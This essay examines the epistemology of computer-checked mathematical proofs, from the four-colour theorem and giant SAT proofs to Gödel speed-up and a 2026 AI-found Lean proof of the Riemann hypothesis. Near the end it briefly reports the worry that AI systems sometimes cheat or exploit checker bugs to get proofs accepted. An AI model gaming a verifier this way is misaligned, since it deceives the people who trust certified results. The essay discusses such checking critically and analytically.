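In 1998, Burge argued that this kind of trust can be a priori. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey 2024) explains and defends his position. Burge built on his earlier view that someone who uses a remembered lemma relies on its proof, not on a premise about their memory. He counted memory among the resources people need to reason at all, and held that they may trust such resources unless they have a reason not to. He thought a computer doing a mathematician's reasoning was the same kind of resource.

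On this view, step 4 of Tymoczko's argument is wrong. Appel and Haken had a priori grounds for accepting the printout, and these did not include the premise that the machine was reliable. Their grounds were fallible, because they would have had to stop believing the result if they had learned that the machine was faulty. But they didn't need to prove beforehand that it was working.

By 2011, Burge had taken back an important part of this, his 1993 claim that people can know things a priori through testimony. Graham gives the reason in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018). To learn something from a speaker, a listener has to hear the words correctly, and this hearing is part of what makes the resulting belief reliable. The hearing therefore contributes to the justification and makes it empirical, though Burge called it "barely empirical". He was writing about what people say to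 one another, but reading a printout also depends on perception, and it is hard to see why it should be an exception.

Someone reading an ordinary proof uses their eyes too, but each line gives them a mathematical reason that they can assess for themselves. A line that reads "all configurations reducible" gives no such reason, and anyone who believes it does so because of where it came from. Begby, in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, thinks it is futile to insist on one label for beliefs with such mixed support. That may be right, but the two kinds of support fail in different ways, so it is still worth distinguishing them.

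Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord reached Burge's original conclusion by a different route in 2007. They separated finding a proof from checking it. Anyone who accepted Appel and Haken's result had to trust a large amount of code written specially for the problem. A proof assistant can instead produce a complete formal proof that a small, fixed program can check, so only the checker needs to be trusted. Georges Gonthier had finished such a proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. A person with unlimited time, paper and patience could apply the checker's rules and see that each one is valid. Arkoudas and Bringsjord therefore thought the justification was not fundamentally different from the kind a surveyable proof gives.

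Formal proofs checked by a small program have greatly reduced what people have to take on trust. People still have to trust the physical machine that runs the program, because no one has the patience to carry out its steps by hand.

### Transparent programs and opaque networks

Duede and Davey ask what happens when the computer is a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. They call a program mathematically transparent if people understand both the procedure and how the code carries it out. Appel and Haken's program was transparent. At any moment, they could in principle have said which arrangement it was working on and what it was doing with it.

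(Duede and Davey say that it was checking whether each of 1,834 graphs could take a four-colouring. That would have been easy, and would have proved very little. It was checking reducibility, which takes much longer. Their argument survives the correction, because that procedure is transparent too.)

Suppose a mathematician trains a network to recognise which graphs have a four-colouring, and it never makes a mistake on test cases. It then classifies all the graphs she needs for a theorem as four-colourable. Its track record gives her strong inductive evidence, but she doesn't know what procedure it used, so she can't regard it as having done her reasoning for her. Burge took the same view of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can understand. Simon's case is the same, and Duede and Davey hold that even an excellent record from such a person would not give the rest of us mathematical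 knowledge.

The situation is different if the system produces something people can check for themselves. One of Duede and Davey's examples is a cap set, a collection of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three of them lie on a line (where lines may wrap around the edges). In eight dimensions, the largest known cap set had 496 points until a language model helped to find one with 512. Duede and Davey say that a mathematician can easily check this, but doing so by hand would be slow. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the direct method is to take all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is not in the set. At ten seconds a pair, that would take nine working weeks, so in practice most people would write a program.

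Their last and most important case is an opaque system that produces a proof too long for anyone to read, but writes it out as a formal proof. Mathematicians can then run a transparent checker over it. At any moment they could in principle say which step the checker is on, such as confirming that inference 15,435 follows from two earlier lines by a standard rule. If the checker finds no errors, Duede and Davey argue, people know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true. They don't need to understand how the system found the proof. Simon's colleagues could do the same if they could get him to write everything down.

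### Does mechanizing our reasoning give us its results?

Burge, and later Duede and Davey, argue that because a program mechanizes what mathematicians do, its output gives mathematicians the kind of knowledge they would have had from doing the work themselves. But that work might not have given them any knowledge. An IBM 370-168 carried out at least a million instructions a second, or more than four trillion in 1,200 hours. A person doing one a second would take about 140,000 years. Even with only one slip in every million steps, they would make over four million mistakes, so nobody should believe their answer.

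So the comparison has to be with an ideal calculator who never gets tired or makes a slip. The obvious reason to think that the mainframe resembled this ideal more than it resembled a real person is that, in people's long experience, computers rarely make arithmetical errors. Burge wanted to do without this empirical premise.

It also isn't clear that a program has to work the way a person would. The programs that look for enormous primes multiply numbers with millions of digits by a method based on Fourier transforms, which nobody would use by hand. Mathematicians accept this because they can prove that the method gives the right product, provided that rounding errors stay small. They only need to understand why the method works. Duede and Davey's definition of transparency already covers this, so Duede and Davey can drop the claim that the machine does exactly what a human would do.

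Testing raises a more serious difficulty. Nobody has to test their memory before relying on it, and it's hard to see how they could, since they would have to remember the results. But a mathematician who believed the first output of an untested program would be careless, however transparent the program was. Duede and Davey agree that programmers must run tests, but they say the tests only establish that the machine can do our reasoning, and that afterwards the justification comes from the reasoning itself.

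A teacher marks hundreds of a child's sums before trusting the child to add. When the child later works out that 47 + 38 = 85, nobody thinks this knowledge rests on the marks, since the child has both numbers in view and carries out the addition. But for a parent in the next room who only hears "85", the child's record in arithmetic is a large part of the reason to believe it. Someone who reads the output of a four-trillion-step computation is in the same position as the parent.

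People do know a priori that if this program ran as written and printed this result, then everything on the list is reducible. With the human part of the proof added, the theorem follows. But people know empirically that the program ran as written, because that is a fact about some hardware in the 1970s. Tymoczko's view was close to this, since he accepted that people can know a priori that the theorem follows from the part the computer did.

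No such conditional holds for the neural network. Even if it ran without error, its answer could be wrong, because nobody has shown that a network with those weights always classifies graphs correctly. So Duede and Davey draw their line in the right place, and a checker does make up for an opaque source, though it doesn't make the resulting knowledge purely a priori.

### What changes if the knowledge is empirical

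Secco and Pereira list four traditional beliefs that Tymoczko thought people would have to give up or modify: that mathematicians know all theorems a priori, that mathematics has no empirical content, that it relies only on proofs and never on experiments, and that its theorems are more certain than anything in natural science.

The first belief is false if it covers everyone who accepts a theorem because of a computer run, but it was already doubtful for people who had read the theorem in a textbook. The second belief is still tenable because, as Teller pointed out, an experiment establishes that a meter gave a certain reading at a certain time, whereas the four-colour theorem is not about times, places or computers.

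The third belief is the most likely to cause confusion, because "experiment" suggests trying some cases and generalising. Paulson insists that computer proofs are nothing like that. In 2023 he observed that extensive calculations suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but that nobody accepted them as a proof. Mathematicians have good reason to be strict. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, among the whole numbers up to any limit from 2 onwards, at least half have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeated factors separately). This is true for every limit up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one, so perfect calculations for the first 900 million limits would have supported a false claim. That can't happen when a program has gone through all the cases, and the only empirical doubt is whether it really did.

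How certain we can be of a computed result depends on the machine, the program, and what we compare them with. Seven hundred pages of hand calculation, for example, is not a high standard of certainty.

In practice, someone who doubts a step in an ordinary proof can reread it, but someone who doubts a long computation has to repeat it, preferably on other hardware and with a program that somebody else wrote. Appel and Haken's referees used an independent program to check the reducibility results, and they checked the discharging argument against the full notes. Appel called the result an "easily replicable proof", a description usually applied to experiments.

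Another exhaustive search shows why replication matters. A projective plane of order 10 would be an arrangement of 111 points and 111 lines, with 11 points on each line, in which any two lines meet at exactly one point. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether one exists, and in 1989 a computer search led by Clement Lam found that none does. Lam reported that the Cray supercomputer used for the search had undetected errors about once every thousand hours, so he expected two or three during the search. He argued, sensibly but on entirely empirical grounds, that such an error was extremely unlikely to have hidden a plane. Paulson mentions that a later team confirmed the result with a SAT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. That team also found inconsistencies in the earlier searches, which had relied on specially written code and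 left no proof for others to check. This supports Arkoudas and Bringsjord's advice to trust one small checker instead.

Most people accept such results for even less direct reasons. In *the four color theorem*, the computer scientist Richard Lipton (2009) writes that he tends to believe Appel and Haken's proof without first-hand knowledge of it. He knows Appel's son, who helped with the programming, and he admires Haken's modesty in claiming credit for only the last 20 percent of the work.

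### Two hundred terabytes

The most extreme case Paulson discusses involves Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that it is impossible to colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

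Anyone can check the first half of this result by taking a list of 7,824 colours and going through the triples, which would take a few days. To check the second half, they would have to rule out all 2^7,825 ways of colouring the numbers, a figure with more than 2,300 digits. Heule and his colleagues translated the problem into logic. Each triple gives two conditions, that its numbers are not all red and that they are not all blue. A SAT solver tries out colours, and when it reaches a contradiction it records a new condition that rules out the combination responsible. If the conditions eventually contradict each other, no colouring is possible, and the list of recorded conditions is a proof. Their proof took about two days to produce on 800 processor cores and filled 200 terabytes. At a thousand characters a minute, a person would need about 380,000 years to read it.

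The solver used rules of thumb to decide which numbers to colour first, and nobody has to explain why they worked. A separate program checked that each recorded condition was legitimate. This is the structure Duede and Davey recommend, with a transparent checker at the end. Anyone who accepts the result knows that there is no colouring if the checker ran correctly, and has good empirical evidence that it did.

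Paulson suggests that people might also gain confidence by surveying small parts of the proof, chosen wherever they like. How much this helps depends on how common errors are. If one step in a hundred were wrong, a reader who checked a thousand random steps would almost certainly find a mistake. But if the proof had a trillion steps and only one was wrong, a reader who checked a million at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, even though that one error could invalidate the proof.

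## Can a short proof replace an impossibly long computation?

Heule, Kullmann and Marek produced a 200-terabyte proof because they had no argument that would let them avoid the search. Some problems that look just as hopeless do have such an argument.

### Dominoes on a damaged chessboard

Suppose someone cuts two opposite corners off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? They cannot, and proving it doesn't require trying every arrangement. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A domino always covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each.

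The argument is just as short for a board a million squares wide, where no computer could check every arrangement. Anyone who follows it knows a priori that every arrangement fails, without checking any of them.

McCarthy (1964) conjectured in *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* that programs would find this problem very difficult, because the usual proof depends on counting. Programs normally receive the problem without the colours, as a true-or-false variable for each place where a domino could go (760 on a 20 × 20 board) and conditions requiring exactly one domino on every square. Many SAT solvers then reason in ways that amount to a single rule, called resolution, which infers "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Dantchev and Riis (2001) proved in *Planar tautologies hard for resolution* that the length of any resolution proof for this problem grows exponentially with the width of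 the board. A solver that uses only this rule therefore has no short proof to find, however well it is programmed.

The computation grows quickly with the size of the board. *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (Heule, Kiesl and Biere) reports that no solver in a 2018 competition could handle boards 19 or 20 squares wide within 5,000 seconds. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that a strong modern solver's proof for the 20 × 20 board had more than 65 million lines.

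The proof becomes short again if the rules allow it to introduce new variables. Bryant and colleagues use these variables to keep a running count of the two colours modulo 3, which is enough because the colours differ by two squares and two is not a multiple of three. Their proofs work for boards more than 1,000 squares wide.

Heule and colleagues found a short argument that doesn't mention colours. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, cover a 2 × 2 block that two vertical dominoes could also cover. So if the board has a covering, it has one without any such horizontal pair, and a program can ignore every arrangement that contains one. After one more swap of this kind, so few arrangements remain that an ordinary solver can handle them. The researchers noticed the trick while studying proofs that one of their programs had produced.

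Their proof for a 50 × 50 board took 91,665 steps. When they translated it into a more common format with weaker rules, the same argument took nearly 19 million. A proof's length depends heavily on the rules it may use.

### Winning at Hex without knowing how

A short proof can also answer one question about a game and leave a closely related one open. In Hex, two players take turns colouring cells on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons. One tries to connect the top to the bottom and the other the left to the right. On a full board, exactly one of the players has made their connection, so there are no draws, and one of the players must be able to force a win. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, give John Nash's proof that it is the first player:

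1. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy.
2. The first player could then colour any cell, ignore it, and follow that strategy as if they were the second player.
3. If the strategy ever calls for the cell they have already coloured, they can colour any other free cell instead.
4. An extra cell never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win.
5. Both players can't win the same game, so the second player has no winning strategy.

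This proof works for a board of any size, but it doesn't identify a winning move for the first player. Bodwin and Grossman point out that such proofs can be arbitrarily uninformative. For example, a chess player who may choose their colour can force at least a draw, because if either colour has a forced win, they can choose it. The proof is correct, but it doesn't show which colour to choose.

Extracting a winning move from an argument like Nash's may be hard in general. Bodwin and Grossman studied a class of games that includes Hex, in which players claim items and each tries to complete a winning set. They proved that finding a good first move is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even when draws are impossible. Their result is about the class as a whole, so there could still be an easy way to find the best opening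 in Hex itself. In another game in the class, players claim links between points, and finding a good first move is trivial because all the links are alike.

Strategy stealing doesn't work in chess because having to move can be a disadvantage. The logician Harvey Friedman has conjectured that chess has no comparable shortcut.

### Gödel's claim about the length of proofs

In 1936 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel claimed that stronger rules can make some proofs far shorter. First-order arithmetic covers statements about whole numbers. Second-order arithmetic adds statements about sets of numbers, third-order arithmetic adds statements about sets of those sets, and so on. Going up one level makes new theorems provable. Gödel claimed that it also shortens the proofs of infinitely many theorems that were already provable "by an extraordinary amount".

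*Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) states this claim precisely, and logicians call the effect proof speed-up. For any function g that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, some theorems of the lower system have a proof of some length k in the higher system but need more than g(k) steps in the lower one. If g(k) is 2ᵏ, for example, a proof of 100 steps replaces one of more than 10³⁰.

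Gödel never published a proof. In 1952, Andrzej Mostowski proved a version that counts symbols instead of steps, and Rohit Parikh and Jan Krajíček later proved versions that count steps but restrict the language. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) contains the first publicly known proof for arithmetic with ordinary addition and multiplication.

Let T be first-order arithmetic, and assume that it is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from its axioms. Logicians can write a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in T with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If it had such a proof, the sentence would be false, and checking that proof within T would prove it false. T would then be inconsistent. So the sentence has no such proof, which means that it is true.

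The sentence does have a long proof in T. There are only finitely many strings of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, so a proof can check each one and confirm that none of them proves the sentence. But in a stronger system that can prove T's consistency, the argument in the last paragraph is itself a proof that takes a manageable number of pages to write out in full.

### Boolos's curious inference

Sentences about their own proofs are rather artificial. The American logician George Boolos gave a much more natural example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It has five premises, which Ketland (2025) sets out in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*. They concern an object 1, two functions s and f, and a property D:

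1. f(n, 1) = s(1), for every n.
2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x))), for every x.
3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x)), for every n and x.
4. The object 1 has property D.
5. If x has property D, so does s(x).

The conclusion is that f(s(s(s(s(1)))), s(s(s(s(1))))) has property D.

The inference seems obvious once the notation is clear. If s means "add one", the conclusion is about f(5, 5). By premises 4 and 5, the number 1 has D, so 2 has it, so 3 has it, and so on through all the positive whole numbers. Premises 1 to 3 are instructions for calculating f, and the result is always a positive whole number, so f(5, 5) has D.

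But f grows extraordinarily fast:

| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(1, x) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| f(2, x) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| f(3, x) | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| f(4, x) | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | a tower of 65,536 twos |

A tower of twos is 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on. A tower of five twos already has 19,729 digits, and f(5, 5) is far larger than the last entry in the table.

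First-order logic can express "every object" but not "every property" or "every set of objects". Roughly speaking, a first-order derivation has to work out f(5, 5) in the form s(s(s(…1…))) and then apply premise 5 once for each s. Boolos proved that any derivation in a standard textbook system has at least f(4, 4) symbols, and called writing one out "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility". For systems that don't allow lemmas, *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of steps at around f(5, 5). Allowing first-order lemmas doesn't make the proof short enough to write out. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) explains that the useful lemma is about properties in general, which first-order logic can't express.

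In second-order logic, which can express it, the proof fits on about a page. Ketland's version goes roughly like this:

1. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains s(x). Let N be the set of all things that belong to every inductive set. N is itself inductive.
2. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D.
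3. f(1, 1) is s(1), which is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, s(x)), because premise 2 just applies s twice more. So f(1, x) is in N for every x in N.
4. Now suppose that, for some n, f(n, x) is in N for every x in N. The same is then true of s(n). To begin with, f(s(n), 1) is s(1), which is in N. And if f(s(n), x) is in N, then f(s(n), s(x)) is too, because by premise 3 it is f(n, y) for some y in N.
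5. So f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are. Since 5 is in N, so is f(5, 5), and by step 2 it has property D.

Nobody has to calculate any large value of f. Ketland divided the proof into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle quickly verified each one. Benzmüller and colleagues tested whether programs could find the proof unaided. The provers they tried couldn't find it from the premises alone. But when the researchers added one definition of what it means for f(x, y) to belong to every inductive set, a prover called E found the lemmas by itself and finished the proof in a few milliseconds.

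People readily see that the inference is valid, and they can't be doing so by anything like a first-order derivation. Boolos therefore concluded that no standard first-order system is "a satisfactory idealization" of how people recognise logical consequences, even though the inference is itself first-order, with nothing about sets in its premises or conclusion.

### Do the short proofs assume too much?

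Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, thought the example also mattered for the theory of knowledge, and gave some everyday cases. If a hundred people live in the 99 houses of a street, at least two of them share a house. A teacher with fifteen handouts for twenty students can tell at once that some must share. But first-order logic has no built-in numbers, so "there are a hundred people" becomes a long statement about a hundred different individuals. Ketland estimates that deriving the conclusion about the houses this way would probably take more than 100 million symbols. With numbers, sets and functions, the proof takes a few lines.

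The short proof of Boolos's inference relies on comprehension, the principle that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that satisfy it. The definition of N uses this principle in a way that some mathematicians have distrusted for over a century, because it picks out N by referring to all inductive sets, and N is one of them. The proof therefore doesn't establish the conclusion for someone who accepts the five premises but not comprehension.

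Ketland uses this to argue against nominalists, who deny that numbers and sets exist. A nominalist agrees that two of the hundred people share a house, but can't go through the long derivation and doesn't believe in the objects the short one relies on, so they need another way to explain how they know it. One possible explanation comes from Boolos himself, who had argued in 1984 that people can read second-order statements as being about some things, in the plural, and not about a set that contains them. This reading avoids sets but still needs the extra assumption, because the plural version of comprehension allows just as many inferences as the original.

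Sometimes the stronger principles shorten proofs without adding any new arithmetical theorems. Ketland mentions ACA₀, a second-order theory that extends first-order Peano arithmetic. Every arithmetical statement with a proof in ACA₀ also has a proof in Peano arithmetic, though the second proof may be vastly longer. So someone who accepts only Peano arithmetic could treat a short ACA₀ proof as evidence that a long proof in Peano arithmetic exists. They would still have to infer that the statement is true from the fact that Peano arithmetic proves it, without reading the long proof.

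### Accepting a theorem because it has a proof

The missing step is simple to state:

1. Everything that system S proves is true.
2. S proves A.
3. So A is true.

The first line is the reflection principle for S. Together with the second, it lets people accept A without reading S's proof of it. When a theorem has a machine-checked proof, the evidence for the second line is that a computer ran a checker and reported no errors. The first line is a mathematical claim and might have its own proof.

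The proof can't come from S if S is like the systems mathematicians use. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, states that no consistent system T can prove its own consistency if T contains a modest amount of arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms. The reasoning is close to the speed-up argument, without the length limit. It uses a sentence that amounts to "this sentence has no proof in T". If T is consistent, the sentence has no proof in T, so it is true. This argument is elementary enough to carry out inside T. So if T could prove its own consistency, it could also prove the sentence, which would make the sentence false and T inconsistent.

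A sound system is consistent, because it can't prove that 0 = 1. So T can't prove its own soundness either. (The reverse doesn't hold. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it stays consistent when someone adds the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", because by Gödel's theorem it can't refute that axiom.)

One might still hope that T could prove its own reliability about particular statements, such as the Riemann hypothesis. In 1955 the German logician Martin Löb proved that this works only when it is no use. Löb's theorem states that if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A. Gödel's theorem gives a quick way to see why:

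1. Suppose T does not prove A. Then adding "not A" to its axioms gives a system T′ that is still consistent.
2. Suppose also that T proves "if T proves A, then A". Since T′ contains this and "not A", it proves that T does not prove A.
3. But that amounts to proving that T′ is consistent, because T′ could contain a contradiction only if A followed from T.
4. So T′ is a consistent system that proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

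Mathematicians can't use their usual axioms to show that a proof of a conjecture from those axioms would be trustworthy, unless the conjecture already follows from them.

This may not be a great loss. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, so a proof in T that T is consistent should not reassure anyone who doubts T.

A system can prove more limited things about itself. For any particular number n, T can prove that no derivation of n symbols or fewer ends in a contradiction. Buss reports that the logician Pavel Pudlák showed that the shortest such proof has a length at most proportional to n, and at least roughly proportional to n/(log n)². One such proof covers every possible derivation of up to n symbols, but if derivations of that length are too long for anyone to read, the proof probably is too.

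### What a stronger system adds

Set theory can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true. The axioms are true of the whole numbers and the rules lead only from truths to truths, so the result follows by induction on the number of lines in a proof. The argument takes a few pages at most and covers proofs of every length. Peano arithmetic can't reproduce it because, as Alfred Tarski showed in the 1930s, arithmetic can't define truth for all of its own statements.

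This won't persuade anyone who seriously doubts arithmetic, since set theory assumes everything arithmetic does and much more. Set theory also can't prove its own soundness, so proving that would take a stronger system.

People who already accept the stronger system do gain something, because they can believe a statement once they learn that it has a proof in arithmetic, however long. The gain is greatest when the certified system is very weak. Resolution, for instance, has one simple rule, and ordinary arithmetic is more than enough to prove that the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood. Someone who uses arithmetic every day therefore has no reason to doubt the soundness of resolution when they look at a 65-million-line proof about dominoes. They only need to know whether it really is a resolution proof. A checker can test this, and programmers have formally verified some of these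 checkers.

In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent, using very elementary reasoning and one strong principle, a form of induction along an infinite ordering much longer than the whole numbers. His methods were stronger than Peano arithmetic in one respect and weaker in others. Someone who finds that principle clearer than arithmetic's full set of axioms learns something from the proof, but probably few people do find it clearer.

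### Does accepting a theory commit someone to its soundness?

Most people who accept arithmetic would agree that it doesn't prove falsehoods. Perhaps they don't need a stronger system to justify this belief, because it was already part of what they accepted.

The English mathematician Alan Turing developed this idea in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). He started with a theory, added the statement that it is consistent, then added the statement that the enlarged theory is consistent, and so on. After all the finite stages, he combined them into one theory and repeated the process from there. Turing proved that every true statement of the form "every whole number passes this mechanical test" has a proof at some such stage. The Riemann hypothesis can be put in this form, so the result seems to offer a way to know a great deal by repeatedly accepting that the theories one already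 trusts are consistent.

Beyond the finite stages, someone has to describe which theories are being combined, and many descriptions are possible. Turing's proof uses a description built from the statement being proved. As Turing realised, people can tell that it describes a legitimate stage only if they already know the statement is true, so they can't learn that it is true from the proof.

In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman replaced consistency statements with stronger reflection principles and showed that every true statement of arithmetic then has a proof at some stage. The choice of descriptions raises the same problem, but Feferman also gave a reason for taking each step. The new axioms only express what follows if the old theory's theorems are true, so somebody who trusts the old theory has good reason to accept them.

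In *Arithmetical Reflection and the Provability of Soundness* (2015), the philosopher Walter Dean disputed the claim that accepting a theory commits people to reflection. He considered people whose reasons for accepting a theory don't justify anything stronger. A finitist, for example, accepts a weak theory of calculation called primitive recursive arithmetic but is suspicious of reasoning about the infinite totality of numbers. Adding a natural reflection principle to that theory gives the whole of Peano arithmetic. If accepting the weak theory committed finitists to that principle, they would be committed to what they reject, and their position would be impossible to hold. Dean thought that they could coherently decline to accept the principle.

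It seems that a finitist who reads proofs can work through a theory one proof at a time, accepting each theorem as they reach it, and never form an opinion about all the theorems at once. But if they believe a theorem because a machine has reported that a proof exists, their reason for believing it includes the assumption that what the theory proves is true, at least for theorems of that kind, and they need some justification for that assumption.

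### What an accurate and trusted AI system must miss

Panigrahy and Sharan (2026), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's reasoning to AI systems. Their result depends entirely on three definitions:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may decline to answer.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on proofs, tests or both, and it may be wrong.
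- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning in these senses. One of their examples is deciding whether a computer program always stops. Let A be an AI system that does this, and suppose for simplicity that A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. We can write a program P that runs A on P's own code. If A answers "always stops", P loops forever. Otherwise, P stops immediately.

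If A is accurate, it can't answer "always stops", because the program would then run forever and the answer would be false. So A gives some other answer or declines, and the program stops. People who trust A can follow this argument and conclude that the program stops. Since A can't give that answer, they can solve a problem that A can't.

A longer version covers systems that might run forever or answer at random. There the program doesn't run A. It receives another program together with a record of A's computation on it, and first checks that the record is genuine. If the record ends in "always stops", the program runs the other program on the same input and returns something different from its output. An accurate A only approves programs that stop, so this program always stops too. But suppose A approved the program itself. Given its own code and the record of that approval, the program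 would have to run itself on the same input, which would require running itself again, and so on forever. (Panigrahy and Sharan present this half of the argument as if it held for any A, but a system that answered "always stops" to everything would approve the program and simply be wrong. The theorem only needs the accurate case.)

The most relevant version here has a time limit. For any limit, however large, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that won't stop within that many steps if A is accurate. The program stops only if A answers that it won't stop in time. If A gave that answer quickly, the program would stop in time and the answer would be false, so an accurate A must either keep computing for almost the entire limit or decline to answer. People who trust A can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time, and the proof is the same length whether the limit is a thousand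 steps or 10¹⁰⁰. This is the same kind of speed-up as in Gödel's claim, except that it comes from trusting A rather than from proving T's consistency.

The result extends to planning, finding routes through enormous networks, and checking whether a program ever does something harmful. It also holds if A is not required to be perfectly accurate. Suppose A gives its answers with certain probabilities, which are always within 0.25 of the true ones. If A always finishes, there is still a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 and on which A never gives an answer.

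None of this makes people better reasoners than machines. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that Gödel's theorem puts human mathematicians beyond any machine, but Panigrahy and Sharan explicitly do not claim this. They also acknowledge that their result is about the worst case, so an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The problems it must miss are built from the system itself. If a new version is trained to handle one of these problems, the same construction produces another that the new version must miss.

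The people in the argument have proved only that if A is accurate, the program stops. A could prove this conditional too. To conclude that the program stops, people must assume that A is accurate, and the definition of trust doesn't require them to have a good reason for assuming it. If A has an unnoticed flaw and answers "always stops", the program will run forever, and everyone who trusted A will have a short, convincing argument for a false conclusion.

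The argument also doesn't depend on the difference between people and machines. If Alice never asserts anything false, she can't assert the sentence "Alice will never assert this sentence", so that sentence is true. Anyone else who trusts Alice, including a computer, can work this out and say so.

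## What do we know when a machine has checked a proof that nobody has read?

Someone who accepts a theorem because a computer has checked its proof is assuming that the check went as reported and that the proof system is sound. In November 2026, mathematicians had to judge whether both assumptions held for the most famous open problem in their field.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at complex numbers with real part ½. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that this would give the best possible bound on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

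On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, where Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right setting before Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, with no paper for people to read.

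Alpöge wrote that he had left out the paper because it was more than 250,000 pages long. The number was repeated around the world, as *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports, and three days later he said it had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages but cites no source. Alpöge also guessed that most of the code was unnecessary. His colleague Luke Sernau confirmed this on 25 November by posting a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. At ten seconds a line, the original would take more than twenty working years to read, and the rewritten proof about five weeks.

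The Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the original proof long before that, on the day after its release. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They organised their statement around four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the formal statement say what people mean by the theorem?
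2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the checker?

Buzzard wrote the post because of a different release. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, around 45% of them with some Lean code. It later withdrew three papers, none with Lean code, over a sign error. Buzzard disagreed with two reactions to this. Some people concluded that the papers with Lean code must be correct, while others thought that passing Lean's check meant little, since Lean had recently had a serious bug and AI systems sometimes cheat.

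### Does the formal statement say what people mean?

A kernel, the small part of a proof assistant that checks every step, can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this is false. The statement still compiles, because a statement doesn't have to be true to be well formed.

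Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover that mistake, because a sound checker never accepts a proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove are more dangerous. If the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis covered only numbers with real part greater than 1, it would have a short, correct proof but establish nothing new, because mathematicians have known since the nineteenth century that the zeta function is never zero there.

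Similarly, of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's release, Buzzard found around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all of OpenAI's formal proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. Anyone with a computer can run this check, but a person has to compare the code with the paper to discover that the code proves only a corollary.

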